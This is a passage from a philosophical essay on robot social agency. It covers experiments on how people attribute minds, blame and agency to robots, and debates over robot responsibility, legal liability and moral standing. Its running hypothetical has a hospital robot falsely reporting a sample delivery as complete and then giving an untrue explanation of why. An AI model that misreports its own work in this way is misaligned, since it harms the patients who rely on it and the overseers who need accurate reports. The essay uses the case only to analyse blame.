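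Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the 34 scenes to 353 French speakers and kept the twelve that worked best together as a test. The average score was 50.78 for scenes in which the robot was with a person and 30.62 for scenes in which it was alone. Marchesi and colleagues had found no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they had only tested whether people answered scenes of the same kind in similar ways. Their published averages were about 50 for the thirteen scenes with people and about 35 for the other twenty-one.

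All the photographs show the same robot, so a realist can take this difference as a warning against inferring a robot's capacities from people's descriptions. An interpretivist can reply that a robot responding to a person displays more behaviour to interpret than one looking at a table.

Spatola and colleagues found that people who enjoy demanding thought were slightly more inclined to use mental explanations, although their introduction predicts the opposite. The correlations were weak, at 0.22 for the scenes with a person and 0.26 for those without, but they count against the idea that people use mental words for robots only out of lazy habit.

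The robot's behaviour also affects what people ascribe to it. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* describes a replication in Singapore in which people met iCub in person. Their scores on the questionnaire rose if the robot had behaved in a human-like way, but not if it had behaved like a machine.

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that questionnaires of this sort capture only one aspect of the intentional stance, which is also a way of predicting what the robot will do next. Participants who agree that iCub looked at a ball out of curiosity have described something it has already done, but may have no idea what it will do if someone takes the ball away.

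Van der Woerdt and Haselager studied judgements of agency and blame. They started from the psychologist Bernard Weiner's finding that we judge failure more harshly when it comes from lack of effort than from lack of ability. For example, we feel sorry for a student who worked hard and failed a test, but not for one who went to a party instead of studying. The 63 participants watched seven videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at a task. In one video, half of them saw it drop a toy giraffe it was supposed to put in a box, while the other half saw it get a good grip on the giraffe and throw it away.

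| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Robot seemed unable | Robot seemed not to try |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.12 | 2.80 |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| Disappointment | 1.18 | 1.53 |
| Anger | 2.30 | 2.48 |
| Wish to help | 3.12 | 3.03 |

The differences in agency, blame and disappointment were statistically significant, but those in anger, pity, willingness to help, and wanting to put the robot away or sell it were not. So people distinguished between the two kinds of failure much as they would with a student, but their feelings and reported willingness to act hardly changed. Even the higher ratings for agency and blame were below the midpoint of the scale. Across most of the scales, 35 per cent of the answers were "not at all".

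Van der Woerdt and Haselager admit that effort may not explain the result. A robot that throws a giraffe across the room is surprising, and the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared when they controlled for how predictable participants found the robot. The robot may also have looked playful or stubborn.

They mention two other studies that found more blame. In one, a robot wrongly judged people's performance in a game, which cost them a $20 prize, and 65 per cent of them held it morally accountable to some degree. In the other, people blamed a humanoid robot in a drawing about as much as a human being for a decision that broke a social norm, but they blamed a mechanical-looking one much less for the same decision. The robots' appearance alone therefore affected how much people blamed them.

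### What people do

The participants who said they would help NAO did not have to help it. To avoid relying on such statements, some researchers measure reactions that people don't deliberately control. In gaze-cueing experiments, a robot looks to one side before a target appears, and the experimenters measure whether its gaze has drawn the participant's attention there. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* combines this method with Marchesi's questionnaire and reports that repetitive behaviour by iCub affects both people's answers and how their attention responds to its gaze. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* finds that the width of people's pupils, a sign of mental effort, predicts how sensitive they are to hints of human-likeness in a robot's behaviour.

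These reactions are hard to fake but also hard to interpret. A printed arrow draws people's attention too, even though people don't think it is looking at anything.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites earlier work in which most indirect signs that people saw a mind in a robot or similar machine did not match whether they said it had one. The exception was signs that they saw feelings in it. One indirect measure was the Sally-Anne test, a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Someone who expects Sally to look in the basket has understood that she has a false belief. If Sally is a robot, people may expect it to look in the basket and still deny that it has a mind. This need not be a contradiction, because an out-of-date record of the marble's position is enough to make a robot look in the wrong place.

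Some researchers study recorded encounters instead of using questionnaires and predictions. *When a Robot Comes to Life* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2022) uses conversation analysis, which examines a recording move by move and treats each response as evidence of how the responder understood the previous move. For example, if a woman raises her hand and a man across the street waves back, he has treated her movement as a greeting, even if she was only calling a taxi.

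Pelikan and colleagues lent Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot, to six families in Sweden for a week or two, and closely analysed sixty seconds of one recording. A boy called Oskar was showing the robot to his older sister Selma and her boyfriend Niklas. Cozmo had already scanned Niklas's face, and Niklas, looking at the app on Oskar's phone, said that it had recognised him. Cozmo rolled towards him and said his name. Niklas looked at it, answered "yeah, hello", and looked back at the phone.

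Oskar then typed in his sister Selma's name, and Cozmo scanned her face and called her "Se-ma", which Oskar said sounded like the Swedish word for mustard. Selma laughed with him. A little later she offered Cozmo a fist bump, and nothing happened. Oskar explained that Cozmo didn't want to. "But I want", said Selma, and she kept trying. Soon afterwards Niklas held a finger in front of the robot's eyes to see whether it would react, and Selma pointed out its little camera.

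Pelikan and colleagues find five conditions in this minute. Cozmo had "autonomous" agency when Niklas returned its greeting. It shared hybrid agency with Oskar in the joke about the name. Oskar ascribed agency to it when he said that it didn't want to bump fists. Niklas treated it as a potential agent when he tested it, and it was an object by the time Selma was examining the camera. A questionnaire would probably have missed most of this. If someone had asked Selma afterwards whether Cozmo had a will of its own, she would have had to give one answer for a minute in which she had treated it in several ways.

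Pelikan and colleagues review earlier studies of this kind, which found similar changes. People spoke of a walking aid as alive when it resisted what they were doing. When researchers introduced a robot to a group of toddlers, the roboticists in the room did much to make it seem social.

Cozmo has no speech recognition, so it could not have understood Niklas's "hello". That doesn't affect the analysis by Pelikan and colleagues, because they define agency as a capacity that participants treat the robot as having. They hold that an object can have agency only if people demonstrably treat it as an agent. The recording can't confirm this ascriptivist premise, because the analysis assumes it.

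Oskar's explanation of the failed fist bump shows why the premise matters. If Cozmo's battery had run out just before Selma held out her fist, he could have said the same thing, and on the premise the robot would still have been refusing. A realist would say that it had only stopped working. An interpretivist would agree, because a flat battery would explain the robot's behavior over the next ten minutes much better than a refusal would. Pelikan and colleagues caution that Oskar may not have thought that Cozmo had intentions. Cozmo's makers had also encouraged explanations like his. The robot's sound designer told the researchers that the team had built in mistakes so that real failures would blend in.

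### What people believe exists

We can't be sure what someone believes from their words or behaviour. Datteri (2025) argues that people can use mental words non-literally but can't believe something non-literally. A man who says that the robot thinks an object is an apple may be joking, or saying it for a child's benefit. He could also sincerely believe it and stand silently in front of the robot.

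Datteri therefore classifies people's stances by what they believe about the robot's mental states. Suppose the nurse says, "It knows the lift is broken." She might hold any of these views:

- If she is a *realist*, she believes that the robot knows this.
- If she is an *eliminativist*, she believes that it does not know this.
- If she is a *reductionist*, she doesn't believe that it knows anything about the lift, but she believes that something non-mental makes her remark reasonable, such as an entry in its memory that marks the lift as closed.
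- If she is a *fictionalist*, she believes that it knows this in a story, perhaps one that she is telling a child on the ward.
- If she is an *agnostic*, she has no belief either way.

Some of these positions can be combined, since a fictionalist can also be an eliminativist. Datteri puts instrumentalism in a separate category because it is a decision rather than a belief. To help predict the robot's route, the nurse may decide to assume that it knows about the lift, much as a mathematician assumes something for the sake of a proof.

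Whether someone counts as a realist or a reductionist depends partly on what they mean by "know". An engineer may say that the robot has only a stored entry and therefore knows nothing. A philosopher who thinks any internal state that functions as a belief is a belief may say that the entry is one. They would fall into different categories in a survey, even though they disagree only about what to call the entry.

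In a pilot study published in 2026, Thellman and colleagues asked 66 Swedish speakers directly about their beliefs. Participants chose which of three statements best matched their view of today's robots: that these robots have thoughts and intentions, that they lack genuine thoughts and intentions, or that the participant didn't know. They then chose between similar statements about robots in principle, including future ones. Next they rated their agreement with claims meant to make them reflect, such as "Bacteria can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system". Finally, they answered the question about robots in principle again.

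| Stance | Today's robots | Robots in principle | Same answer after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 3 (4.5%) | 12 (18.2%) | 10 of 12 |
| Agnostic | 16 (24.2%) | 20 (30.3%) | 19 of 20 |
| Anti-realist | 47 (71.2%) | 34 (51.5%) | 31 of 34 |

Anti-realists explained that robots only follow programs, or that they lack a biological basis or consciousness. The three realists about today's robots said the answer depends on how one defines thinking. Realists about robots in principle thought that science might one day reproduce the biological mechanisms behind thought. They were less confident in their answer than other participants, with a median confidence of 2.5 out of 5 compared with 4.

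Significantly more people were realists about robots in principle than about today's robots, and significantly fewer were anti-realists. The difference in anti-realism may be partly due to wording. In the English version that Thellman and colleagues give, the anti-realist statement about today's robots is that they lack "genuine" thoughts, but the word "genuine" is missing from the statement about robots in principle. Someone who thinks that robots have thoughts of a sort could accept the first statement and reject the second.

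Only six of the 66 participants changed their minds after reflecting. Thellman and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the answers expressed beliefs rather than acceptances. They define an acceptance as something a person decides to treat as true for some purpose, which should make it easier to revise. But people may also repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier because they want to be consistent, or because a list of short claims has given them no reason to change it. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that the reflection was brief and general.

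They also acknowledge the limits of their convenience sample, which had a median age of 27 and consisted mostly of people with little experience of robots. Their three categories are much coarser than Datteri's, so an eliminativist, a reductionist and a fictionalist could all have chosen the anti-realist statement. Datteri points out that people who say they don't know are not necessarily agnostics in his sense, since they may have beliefs they haven't noticed. The pilot therefore gives no good estimate of how many people believe in robot minds, but it shows that a yes-or-no question would have hidden the view of about a quarter of these participants.

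### Systems that run on language models

Many people now have more experience with language models, which can describe themselves at length, than with robots. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites work suggesting that a majority may see AI as having authentic mental states or even consciousness. This seems to conflict with a pilot in which only three of 66 people were realists about today's robots, but the studies may have asked different questions. More people will ascribe a mind to an AI system if they can choose a small amount than if they must say whether it has thoughts or lacks them. Thellman and colleagues point out that graded scales assume that having a mind is a matter of degree, which is disputed.

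People also distinguish between kinds of mental capacity. The same paper describes research in which people attributed moderate agency (including thinking and planning) to a robot, but little experience (including feeling and suffering). They judged a dog the other way round. A user could therefore think that a chatbot plans its answers but feels nothing, in which case either "yes" or "no" would be a misleading answer when she is asked whether it has a mind.

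*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, then judged which of a wide range of mental capacities the models have. The machine video explained how the models produce text. Presenting the models as companions affected participants' answers. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They kept the videos simpler than real advertisements or news reports to limit other differences between the messages that could affect the comparison.

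How others treat a robot can have a similar effect. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reviews research showing that people see less mind in AI systems than in living things, though this depends on the system's role and the context. It cites a finding that people attribute more mind to a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. If the staff on a ward are polite to the robot, a new nurse might therefore come to think it has a mind, and might then be polite to it too.

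### Whose ascriptions would count?

Psychologists can study what people ascribe to robots without deciding whether any machine has a mind. One study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines when people attribute a mind to AI, and explicitly takes no position on whether AI has one. It gives the good reason that emotional dependency and misplaced trust come from how people see these systems, whether or not the systems have mental states.

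An ascriptivist who holds, for example, that iCub wants things if people ascribe wants to it has to say whose ascriptions count, and the experiments can't settle that. If the majority decides, she has to account for the 62 of Marchesi's 89 inexperienced participants who leaned towards mechanical explanations, although that result might change if all the photographs showed the robot in company. If the people dealing with the robot decide, then Cozmo had a will of its own for the few seconds in which people in Sweden treated it as having one. If only well-informed people count, she has to say what they must know, since a roboticist and a nurse who has worked with a robot for a year know very different things.

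For interpretivists, only the best interpretation counts, so a survey measures how well people interpret robots, and interpretivists could reject the view of all 66 Swedish participants. People who believe in conferred statuses need evidence of whether a group keeps holding a robot to its word over months of working with it. Lending families a toy for a fortnight provides little evidence of that. The many anti-realists in the pilot don't count against this view either, since the staff of a ward can hold a robot to its word without attributing thoughts to it.

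No result of these surveys could refute realism. Even if all 66 participants had been realists about today's robots, they could all have been wrong. A realist might still use people's judgements as evidence, provided that people are good at detecting the capacity in question. The findings so far give reason to doubt that they are, because company, a robot's appearance, a video and an imagined act of kindness can all affect what people attribute to a robot, and none of them need change how it works inside. But the participants in Singapore did respond to the robot's behaviour, which can be evidence of how it works. A better test would be whether people who had watched two robots that look alike for a week could tell which one makes its own map of the corridor and which one follows a magnetic strip.

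## What do the two accounts imply for blaming robots and for owing them anything?

The experiment with the toy giraffe shows how people react when a robot fails, but not whether a robot ever deserves blame. Suppose the hospital robot leaves a tray of samples in a lift and reports them as delivered, so a patient gets her diagnosis two days late. A realist will ask whether the robot has what an agent needs to deserve blame. An ascriptivist will ask whether our practice of holding each other responsible covers robots, or should. A similar question will come up when the hospital scraps the robot, because somebody may think it deserves better treatment than an old trolley.

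### Blame by appearance

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, describes a standard view on which a responsible agent acts freely, knows right from wrong and is conscious. He objects that we can't check whether anyone meets these conditions, including other people. A court, for example, can't look into a defendant's mind, so it reconstructs what happened, tries to imagine how things looked to the people involved, and judges the defendant by how he appears. He proposes that we treat robots in the same way. On his account, we are justified in ascribing "virtual" agency and responsibility to a robot to the extent that it appears to have the capacities we expect of a responsible person. He leaves open whether it really has those capacities.

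He still thinks some ascriptions are better than others. In 2009 he thought robots failed the test, since they didn't seem to choose freely or apply moral principles. Until a robot passes, he says, we should blame its users and designers, who do appear responsible and so have to show they are not. A robot that could discuss its reasons and argue about whether it was at fault would come closer to passing.

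The comparison with courts is only partly convincing. A court uses observable evidence to find out what the defendant knew, and it should change its verdict if a recording shows that he couldn't have known. Engineers can often look beyond a robot's behaviour. The hospital robot's log may show whether it had registered that the tray was still in the lift, and it would be strange to ignore the log and go by the robot's tone of voice. Coeckelbergh's argument is stronger for consciousness, which no log will reveal.

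Appearances are also easy to change. Suppose two robots run the same software and make the same mistake, but only one has a face that can look guilty. By Coeckelbergh's standard, that robot is the better candidate for blame. The study that compared humanoid and mechanical-looking robots suggests that people may already judge this way. Coeckelbergh knows that designers choose a robot's "mask", as he calls it. But under his standard, that choice lets a manufacturer partly decide whether its products are to blame.

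### Holding someone responsible and being right about it

Daniel Tigard makes a more selective case for holding machines responsible. In *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, Champagne quotes him contrasting two views. On one, responsibility is a process, and holding people responsible comes before their being responsible. On the other, it is an objective property that our responses should reflect. Tigard doesn't want to commit to either extreme.

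According to *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021), Tigard relies on an account with three kinds of responsibility. We can attribute an action to someone's character, ask them to answer for the judgement behind it, or hold them accountable for showing too little regard for others. A machine might be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. For example, if the hospital robot can explain why it reported the delivery, it may be answerable for the mistake even though it has no regard for the patient.

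Champagne gives a reason to be cautious about such explanations. He cites roboticists who found that the parts of a system that produce the most trusted explanations need not be the parts that do the task best. The robot might say that it thought a nurse had taken the tray, when its software actually records every delivery as complete after ten minutes. It would then have responded without being answerable for what it did. We have to know how the robot works to know whether it is answerable, so this part of Tigard's view needs some realism.

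Champagne mainly argues that people care whether an agent is really responsible. His example is a woman who worked as a nurse in Quebec for twenty years, including in the operating room. The hospital dismissed her after a search found no evidence that she had a nursing degree. The president of Quebec's Order of Nurses said the case was serious because she *could* have done something with grave consequences for patients. Champagne concludes that acting like a nurse was not enough, and he expects people to say the same about a machine that acts like a moral agent.

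This is a good objection to judging by appearance, but it supports realism less than Champagne supposes. Being a nurse, in the relevant sense, is largely a conferred status. If the profession had knowingly admitted this woman without a degree, she would have been a nurse, though a badly qualified one. An ascriptivist can therefore agree that her colleagues didn't make her a nurse by treating her as one for twenty years, because they had no authority to admit her to the profession.

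His other example is better. Chinese officials arrest a tourist for spying and ask him where he has hidden a briefcase. He truthfully replies that he doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say, and over a billion people blame him. Their blame doesn't mean he knows where it is. Champagne concludes that being held responsible is not the same as being responsible.

A careful ascriptivist thinks that a practice of blaming people determines what someone has to be like to be blameworthy, not that blame creates knowledge. The viewers' practice requires the tourist to be hiding something, which the tourist isn't, so they are wrong by their own standard. If our practice likewise requires people to have understood what they were doing, we can't extend it to a robot that understands nothing simply by starting to blame robots. We would have to change the practice and then explain why the new practice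 still counted as blame.

Champagne doubts that people will make that change, because the idea that only real moral agents bear real responsibility is so old. This is a prediction about human psychology, and people can keep an old idea for good or bad reasons.

### Keeping the rules

Gogoshin thinks our practice of holding agents responsible requires less than Champagne assumes. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, for whom a responsible agent is a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. She argues that these reactions depend mostly on behaviour. We can't observe people's motives, we seldom ask why somebody behaved well, and people who explain their bad behaviour often make up their reasons afterwards.

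She also argues that such reactions train people in how to behave without necessarily teaching them why. In her example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment is unpleasant, which gives him a reason to turn up next time, but he may have learned only to avoid resentment. The resentment isn't what made his behaviour wrong, since it would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out why he stayed away.

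Gogoshin infers that responsible agents are those with the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require. A robot with this capacity would be responsible and would therefore belong to the moral community as Strawson understands it. It would not be morally autonomous, because it would not act for moral reasons, but she suspects that many people aren't morally autonomous either. She leaves it to others to say whether engineers can build such a robot. She also doesn't argue that belonging to the moral community would give it the rights that come with being able to feel or being a person.

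This position falls between realism and ascriptivism. Whether a robot reliably keeps to moral norms is a fact about the robot, but on Gogoshin's account it matters because our practices make it the test of responsibility. She may underestimate how much reasons also matter in those practices. If the man missed the move because he had stopped to help at a road accident, his friend would probably stop resenting him altogether, even though he broke the same promise. Gogoshin says motives usually matter for deciding on punishment and not for our first reaction, but learning someone's motive can also show us that our first reaction was a mistake.

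Her standard also has an odd consequence for persistent wrongdoers. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to keep them, although we treat them as responsible. A swindler who has cheated his customers every week for thirty years would then be less responsible than a normally honest shopkeeper who did it once. Most of us would say the swindler could have stopped.

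### Legal responsibility

*On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) argues that lawmakers attribute legal responsibility rather than discover it. Waltermann is concerned about cases in which an autonomous system does harm and nobody is liable. Under German law, for example, a software agent can't be liable for breaking a contract. If its operator can show that he violated no obligation himself, the other party bears the loss. Lawmakers could close this gap by making the system itself liable, and Waltermann answers three objections to doing so.

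The first objection is that the law can't hold a machine responsible because a machine isn't a real agent. Waltermann replies that people make the law and can give it any content they like. They have granted legal personhood to companies, ships and rivers. Until 1957, married women in the Netherlands couldn't perform legal acts without their husbands' consent, and the change in their legal position that year didn't reflect any change in their abilities. Waltermann cites the legal theorist Jaap Hage's point that someone who thinks morality partly determines what counts as law can still regard enacted law as a social construct.

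Others object that the law *shouldn't* hold machines responsible, again because they aren't real agents. Waltermann answers that people may not be real agents in the required sense either. In one experiment, participants had to choose a finger and move it when they heard a noise. Magnetic stimulation of the brain determined which finger they moved, but they reported that they had chosen it. In another, participants compared a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They rated the man as better qualified whether he was the streetwise or the well-educated candidate, and thought they were judging by the qualification he had.

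Waltermann claims in her abstract that there is no such thing as real agency, but in the paper she admits that her evidence doesn't prove this. It shows that people are often wrong about why they acted, but not that a driver who steers at a cyclist on purpose is no more of an agent than one who has a heart attack at the wheel. It is easier to accept her more modest conclusion that anyone who opposes legal responsibility for machines should explain what harm it would do, because saying that machines aren't real agents isn't enough.

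One such harm is that people could avoid responsibility by blaming their machines, which also worried the sponsor of the Ohio bill. Waltermann replies that several parties can be liable for the same damage. Under the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding guidelines, a victim can sometimes claim full compensation from any one of them. The patient could then recover everything from the hospital even if the robot was liable too. Waltermann leaves open whether lawmakers should make machines liable. The details of any such law would matter, because a patient required to claim from the robot first would get nothing from it if it had no money.

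### What blame achieves

Besides compensation, the patient may want somebody to understand what those two days were like, to be sorry, and to make sure it doesn't happen again.

Gogoshin, drawing on work by Dina Babushkina, says that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum" because a robot can't feel guilty or receive forgiveness. Champagne agrees with the philosopher Robert Sparrow that something counts as punishment only if its target can suffer. Champagne expects that trials of robots would strike us as even more absurd than medieval trials of inanimate objects.

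Coeckelbergh's proposal allows virtual punishment, in which a robot only has to appear unhappy when people scold it. This might satisfy people's anger without hurting anyone, but he doubts that it would benefit society and thinks it might make it less humane. It may not even satisfy the patient, who is unlikely to feel understood if she knows that the robot hangs its head because a designer thought it would calm people down.

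Reform is more promising. Gogoshin points out that engineers could build robots that treat people's disapproval as a negative reward, so that scolding a robot would make it less likely to repeat the behaviour. But people sometimes disapprove for bad reasons. If a nurse in a hurry scolds the robot for waiting while a patient on crutches goes past, it may learn not to wait. By contrast, if the patient tells the engineers about the lift, they may be able to correct the delivery software in every robot of that model. They can't always correct learned behaviour neatly, but they can take the robot out of service and test it. We rely on blame with people partly because we have no such alternative.

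Gogoshin replies that being responsible is different from being a suitable target of blame, so a robot could be responsible even if blaming it were always pointless. A realist can say this more easily than someone who bases responsibility on our practices, because it is unclear what we would be doing in calling the robot responsible if we neither blamed it nor expected it to make amends. Gogoshin suggests, however, that robots might make amends by doing dangerous repair work. She also wants institutions to help the victims of robots, and of many human wrongdoers, when the wrongdoer can't put things right.

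Champagne takes a different approach to victims' demands for justice. In earlier work on autonomous weapons with Ryan Tonkens, he proposed that the human who switched on a violent robot should be punished. He describes this "blank check" as separating moral responsibility from causal responsibility. But if someone can take on responsibility for harm she didn't cause, her responsibility depends partly on an arrangement between people. Champagne is a realist about whether robots can be responsible, but his proposal needs the responsibility of the person who answers for them to be closer to a conferred status.

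Blaming the robot need not reduce anyone else's blame. If two nurses each leave the medicine room unlocked, we don't have to split the blame between them. The hospital and the manufacturer could also be fully to blame for the lost samples, even if the robot was too. But the patient's attention is limited, and if the robot apologises movingly, she may never ask who decided that it could report a delivery without checking, or who cut the job of the porter who used to check. The manufacturer also has a reason to make it good at apologising. So even someone who thinks robots can be responsible should probably follow Coeckelbergh's advice to start with the users and designers. Hakli and Mäkelä would go further, because they think a robot's engineered goals prevent it from being responsible at all.

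### Properties and relations

We can owe something to a being that isn't responsible for anything, such as a newborn baby. If a robot had moral standing, its interests would matter for its own sake, whether or not it was responsible for its actions. Gogoshin describes how the philosopher Christian List separates moral standing from responsibility. List thinks an AI system could be responsible if it could make moral judgements about its choices, get the information it needed for them, and control what it did. But he thinks current systems lack consciousness and therefore don't matter morally in their own right.

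The view that standing depends on a being's own properties is realist. Showler (2024), in *The Moral Status of Social Robots*, calls it moral individualism, and reports an argument for it by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza:

- If one being deserves some degree of moral standing and another doesn't deserve the same degree, there must be a relevant difference between them.
- There could be robots that don't differ in any relevant way from beings that have standing, such as people.
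- So there could be robots that deserve some degree of standing.

This concerns possible robots, and the hospital robot differs from people in many ways that might matter. Adam Andreotta thinks moral standing requires consciousness, and he doubts that we could recognise consciousness in a robot. We can infer that animals are conscious because their behaviour, biology and evolutionary history resemble ours, but a robot would resemble us at most in its behaviour. Showler describes a thought experiment that counts against relying so heavily on biology. Surgeons gradually replace a woman's brain with silicon chips, and she goes on behaving normally and reporting her experiences. It is hard to believe that she stopped being conscious along the way. This is a reason not to rule out a machine just because of its material, but it applies best to machines that work like a brain, and a delivery robot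 probably doesn't.

Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think we should stop trying to base standing on properties. According to Showler, they complain that terms such as "consciousness" and "sentience" have no settled meaning. Critics of individualism also object that people disagree about which properties matter and that nobody can settle the disagreement. For example, a religious fundamentalist may think only beings with souls count, and pointing out that a dog feels pain won't change his mind.

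Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want us to examine how people come to include some beings in the moral community and exclude others. Naming is one of their examples. Once people call a particular dog Lassie, it is a pet or a member of the family, and they seldom eat it. *Towards a social-relational approach*, an early statement of the relational view, still gives an entity's features a role, but as people experience them in a particular setting. Suppose the porters have named the hospital robot Mabel and always say good night to it. A realist will take this as evidence about the porters, but on the relational view it is part of how a robot comes to have moral standing.

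Showler stresses that Coeckelbergh's view is about how to investigate standing. Coeckelbergh doesn't want to add relations to the list of properties that confer it, since he thinks that would only replace one dogma with another. He is asking us to notice how naming Mabel affects us before we decide how to treat it, not claiming that the name gives it standing. That makes the view harder to refute but less helpful to a hospital manager who has to decide whether to scrap the robot.

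### Whom relations leave out, and who designs them

Vincent Müller objects that if moral standing comes from relations, then anything he happens to care about has it. Showler thinks this objection goes too far. Coeckelbergh recommends patience and openness in deciding who counts, so a relationalist can criticise people who have barely thought about the matter and ask for their reasons. But two thoughtful, open-minded people can still disagree about Mabel, and the relational view gives them little guidance on what should settle the disagreement.

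Kęstutis Mosakas raises the opposite problem, that basing moral standing on relations can exclude somebody who matters. Robinson Crusoe has no social relations on his island, while Paro, a robot seal that feels nothing, has relations with many dementia patients. If relations determined standing, we would have to save Paro before Crusoe. Showler suggests that a relationalist could reply that every human being has had relations with others, if only with the people who cared for them as a baby. The relationalist could also reply that anybody choosing between Crusoe and Paro enters into a relation with Crusoe by doing so.

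The second reply is too broad, because if deciding what to do about something is enough of a relation, the hospital has one with every trolley it throws away. To explain why we should save Crusoe, the relationalist would have to say what is special about our relation to him, and it is hard to do this without mentioning that he can suffer and Paro can't. The first reply covers human beings but not future robots. If engineers built a robot that could feel pain and then forgot about it in a storeroom, nobody would have a relationship with it. A realist could say that the engineers were wronging it, and a theory of standing that didn't imply this would be seriously defective.

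Relations are also open to manipulation. Suppose a manufacturer makes its robots whimper when somebody switches them off. Hospital porters grow fond of the robots, and the hospitals keep paying for service contracts on machines that nobody can bear to scrap. The porters' affection is sincere, but the company produced it for profit. John Danaher's ethical behaviourism holds that we should give a robot moral standing if it consistently behaves like beings that already have it. Gogoshin raises similar worries about this view: we might spend our resources on things that can't give anything back, and a machine that imitated pain could lure people into danger.

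A relationalist can answer that her approach is well suited to exposing such tricks, because it involves examining the social and economic conditions in which people form their attachments. She would ask who decided on the whimper and who profits from it. This is a good reply, but once she has found out, she still needs a reason to disregard the whimper. If her reason is that the sound deceives people, she has to say what it deceives them about, and the obvious answer is that it makes them think the robot is in pain when it isn't. She could instead object that the robot takes attention away from patients, but then she relies on the patients' standing. Designers can also manipulate people's judgements about properties, as they do with the whimper, but a realist can say that the porters have made a mistake.

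*Dangerous liaisons* argues that social AI causes trouble for the relational account of human beings' moral status, as well as for accounts based on human traits. The relational account is vulnerable because, if people's moral status came from how others relate to them, a patient could lose some of it when his visitors began to prefer the company of machines. Most of us would say that he still mattered just as much and that his visitors were neglecting him.

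The hospital can have reasons to treat the robot well even if it owes the robot nothing. Gogoshin notes that some writers object to destructive behaviour towards robots because of its effect on our character. The hospital could forbid its staff to kick the robot because doing so might be bad for their character or frighten patients. Realists and relationalists could both support the rule without deciding whether a kick would wrong the robot.

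### Two ways of deliberating

Showler proposes to reconcile the two views of standing by regarding them as strategies for deliberating about how to treat something. He thinks we need both because they solve different practical problems.

Individualism simplifies our values, which helps when people with different outlooks have to agree on a rule. Members of a research ethics board, for instance, can disagree about religion, animals and the purpose of science and still agree to protect anything that feels pain, because pain seems important from most points of view. If hospitals had to agree on common rules for social robots, Showler would have them identify the people affected, find out which properties seem morally important to those people, and base the rules on those properties.

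Relational thinking preserves the complexity of our values, and Showler recommends it when we want to criticise our society or change ourselves. Films, novels and reflection on our own habits might lead us to ask whether pain is the right thing to care about, which a rule about pain won't do. Showler's example is whether surgeons could one day regard intelligent machines as "fellow surgeons". He thinks answering this requires imagination about what it is to be a surgeon, and that simplifying our values would be the wrong approach.

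To make the two strategies compatible, Showler weakens both views. Individualists must give up the claim that a property such as sentience gives everyone a reason to act, whatever they already value. In his version, whether it gives someone a reason depends on her background values and on how she sees herself, for example as a nurse or a parent. Relationalists must accept that an entity's properties can sometimes be good reasons for how we treat it.

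Many realists will think that accepting Showler's version gives up too much. If everyone on the ethics board were indifferent to pain, they could still coordinate on a rule that protected only animals with attractive fur. An individualist would want to say that the board was overlooking something, but on Showler's version it is hard to see what. Showler could answer that relational reflection might change the members' minds by making them imagine what the animals go through. But it could also make them more attached to the fur, and we can call the first change an improvement only if we already think that suffering matters.

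In a related criticism, John-Stewart Gordon objected that Showler seems to conflate finding out what gives a being moral standing with deciding how to act. He also asked for a clearer account of when to use each strategy. Showler (2024) replies to both points in *Putting the Pragmatic Account of Moral Status to Work*. The distinction between moral standing and how to act matters in practice because a committee may have good reasons to settle on a simple rule that everybody can accept, and the rule may still leave out a being that deserves protection.

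Other writers have tried to combine properties and relations more directly. Nancy Jecker, to whom *Universalism, Pluralism, and the Moral Status of Social Robots* (2024) replies, argues that several combinations of conditions may each be sufficient for being a person, though none is necessary. A being would then not be excluded just because it lacked sophisticated cognitive capacities. But a list of sufficient conditions needs as much defence as a single one, and if it included close relationships with people, the problem of the whimpering robot would return.

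In *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, Liu and Wang (2026) find shortcomings in the three usual standards for moral status (intrinsic properties, relations and behaviour) and propose relational continuity instead. If this means that a relationship has to last, it would rule out a patient's attachment, formed in one afternoon, to a robot that whimpers, but not the porters' relationship with Mabel, whom they have known for years. A manufacturer that sells service contracts would also have a financial incentive to make such relationships last. We would still need to know whether scrapping Mabel would be bad for Mabel or only for the porters.

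## When do the two accounts disagree about the same robot?

Two people who disagree about scrapping Mabel may disagree only about what Mabel can do. To find where the two accounts conflict, we have to apply both to the same facts about a robot.

Four theories set different conditions for counting a robot as a social agent. For a functional realist, the robot must have internal states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions, and must use them to take account of others. A realist about consciousness also requires that the robot feel something. For an interpretivist, the robot is a social agent if the best interpretation of its behaviour is that it takes account of others for reasons. For someone who thinks social agency is a conferred status, it is one if a community accepts it as a participant and acts accordingly. These are simplified versions, and Bickhard, for one, would also ask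 whether the robot has a stake in anything.

### Two robots at a doorway

Two robots reach a narrow warehouse doorway from opposite sides. One is carrying vaccines that have to go back into a fridge, and the other is empty. Each sends the other a radio message indicating how urgent its load is. The empty robot backs up, and the other goes through. Nobody is watching, and the staff have never thought about how the robots do this.

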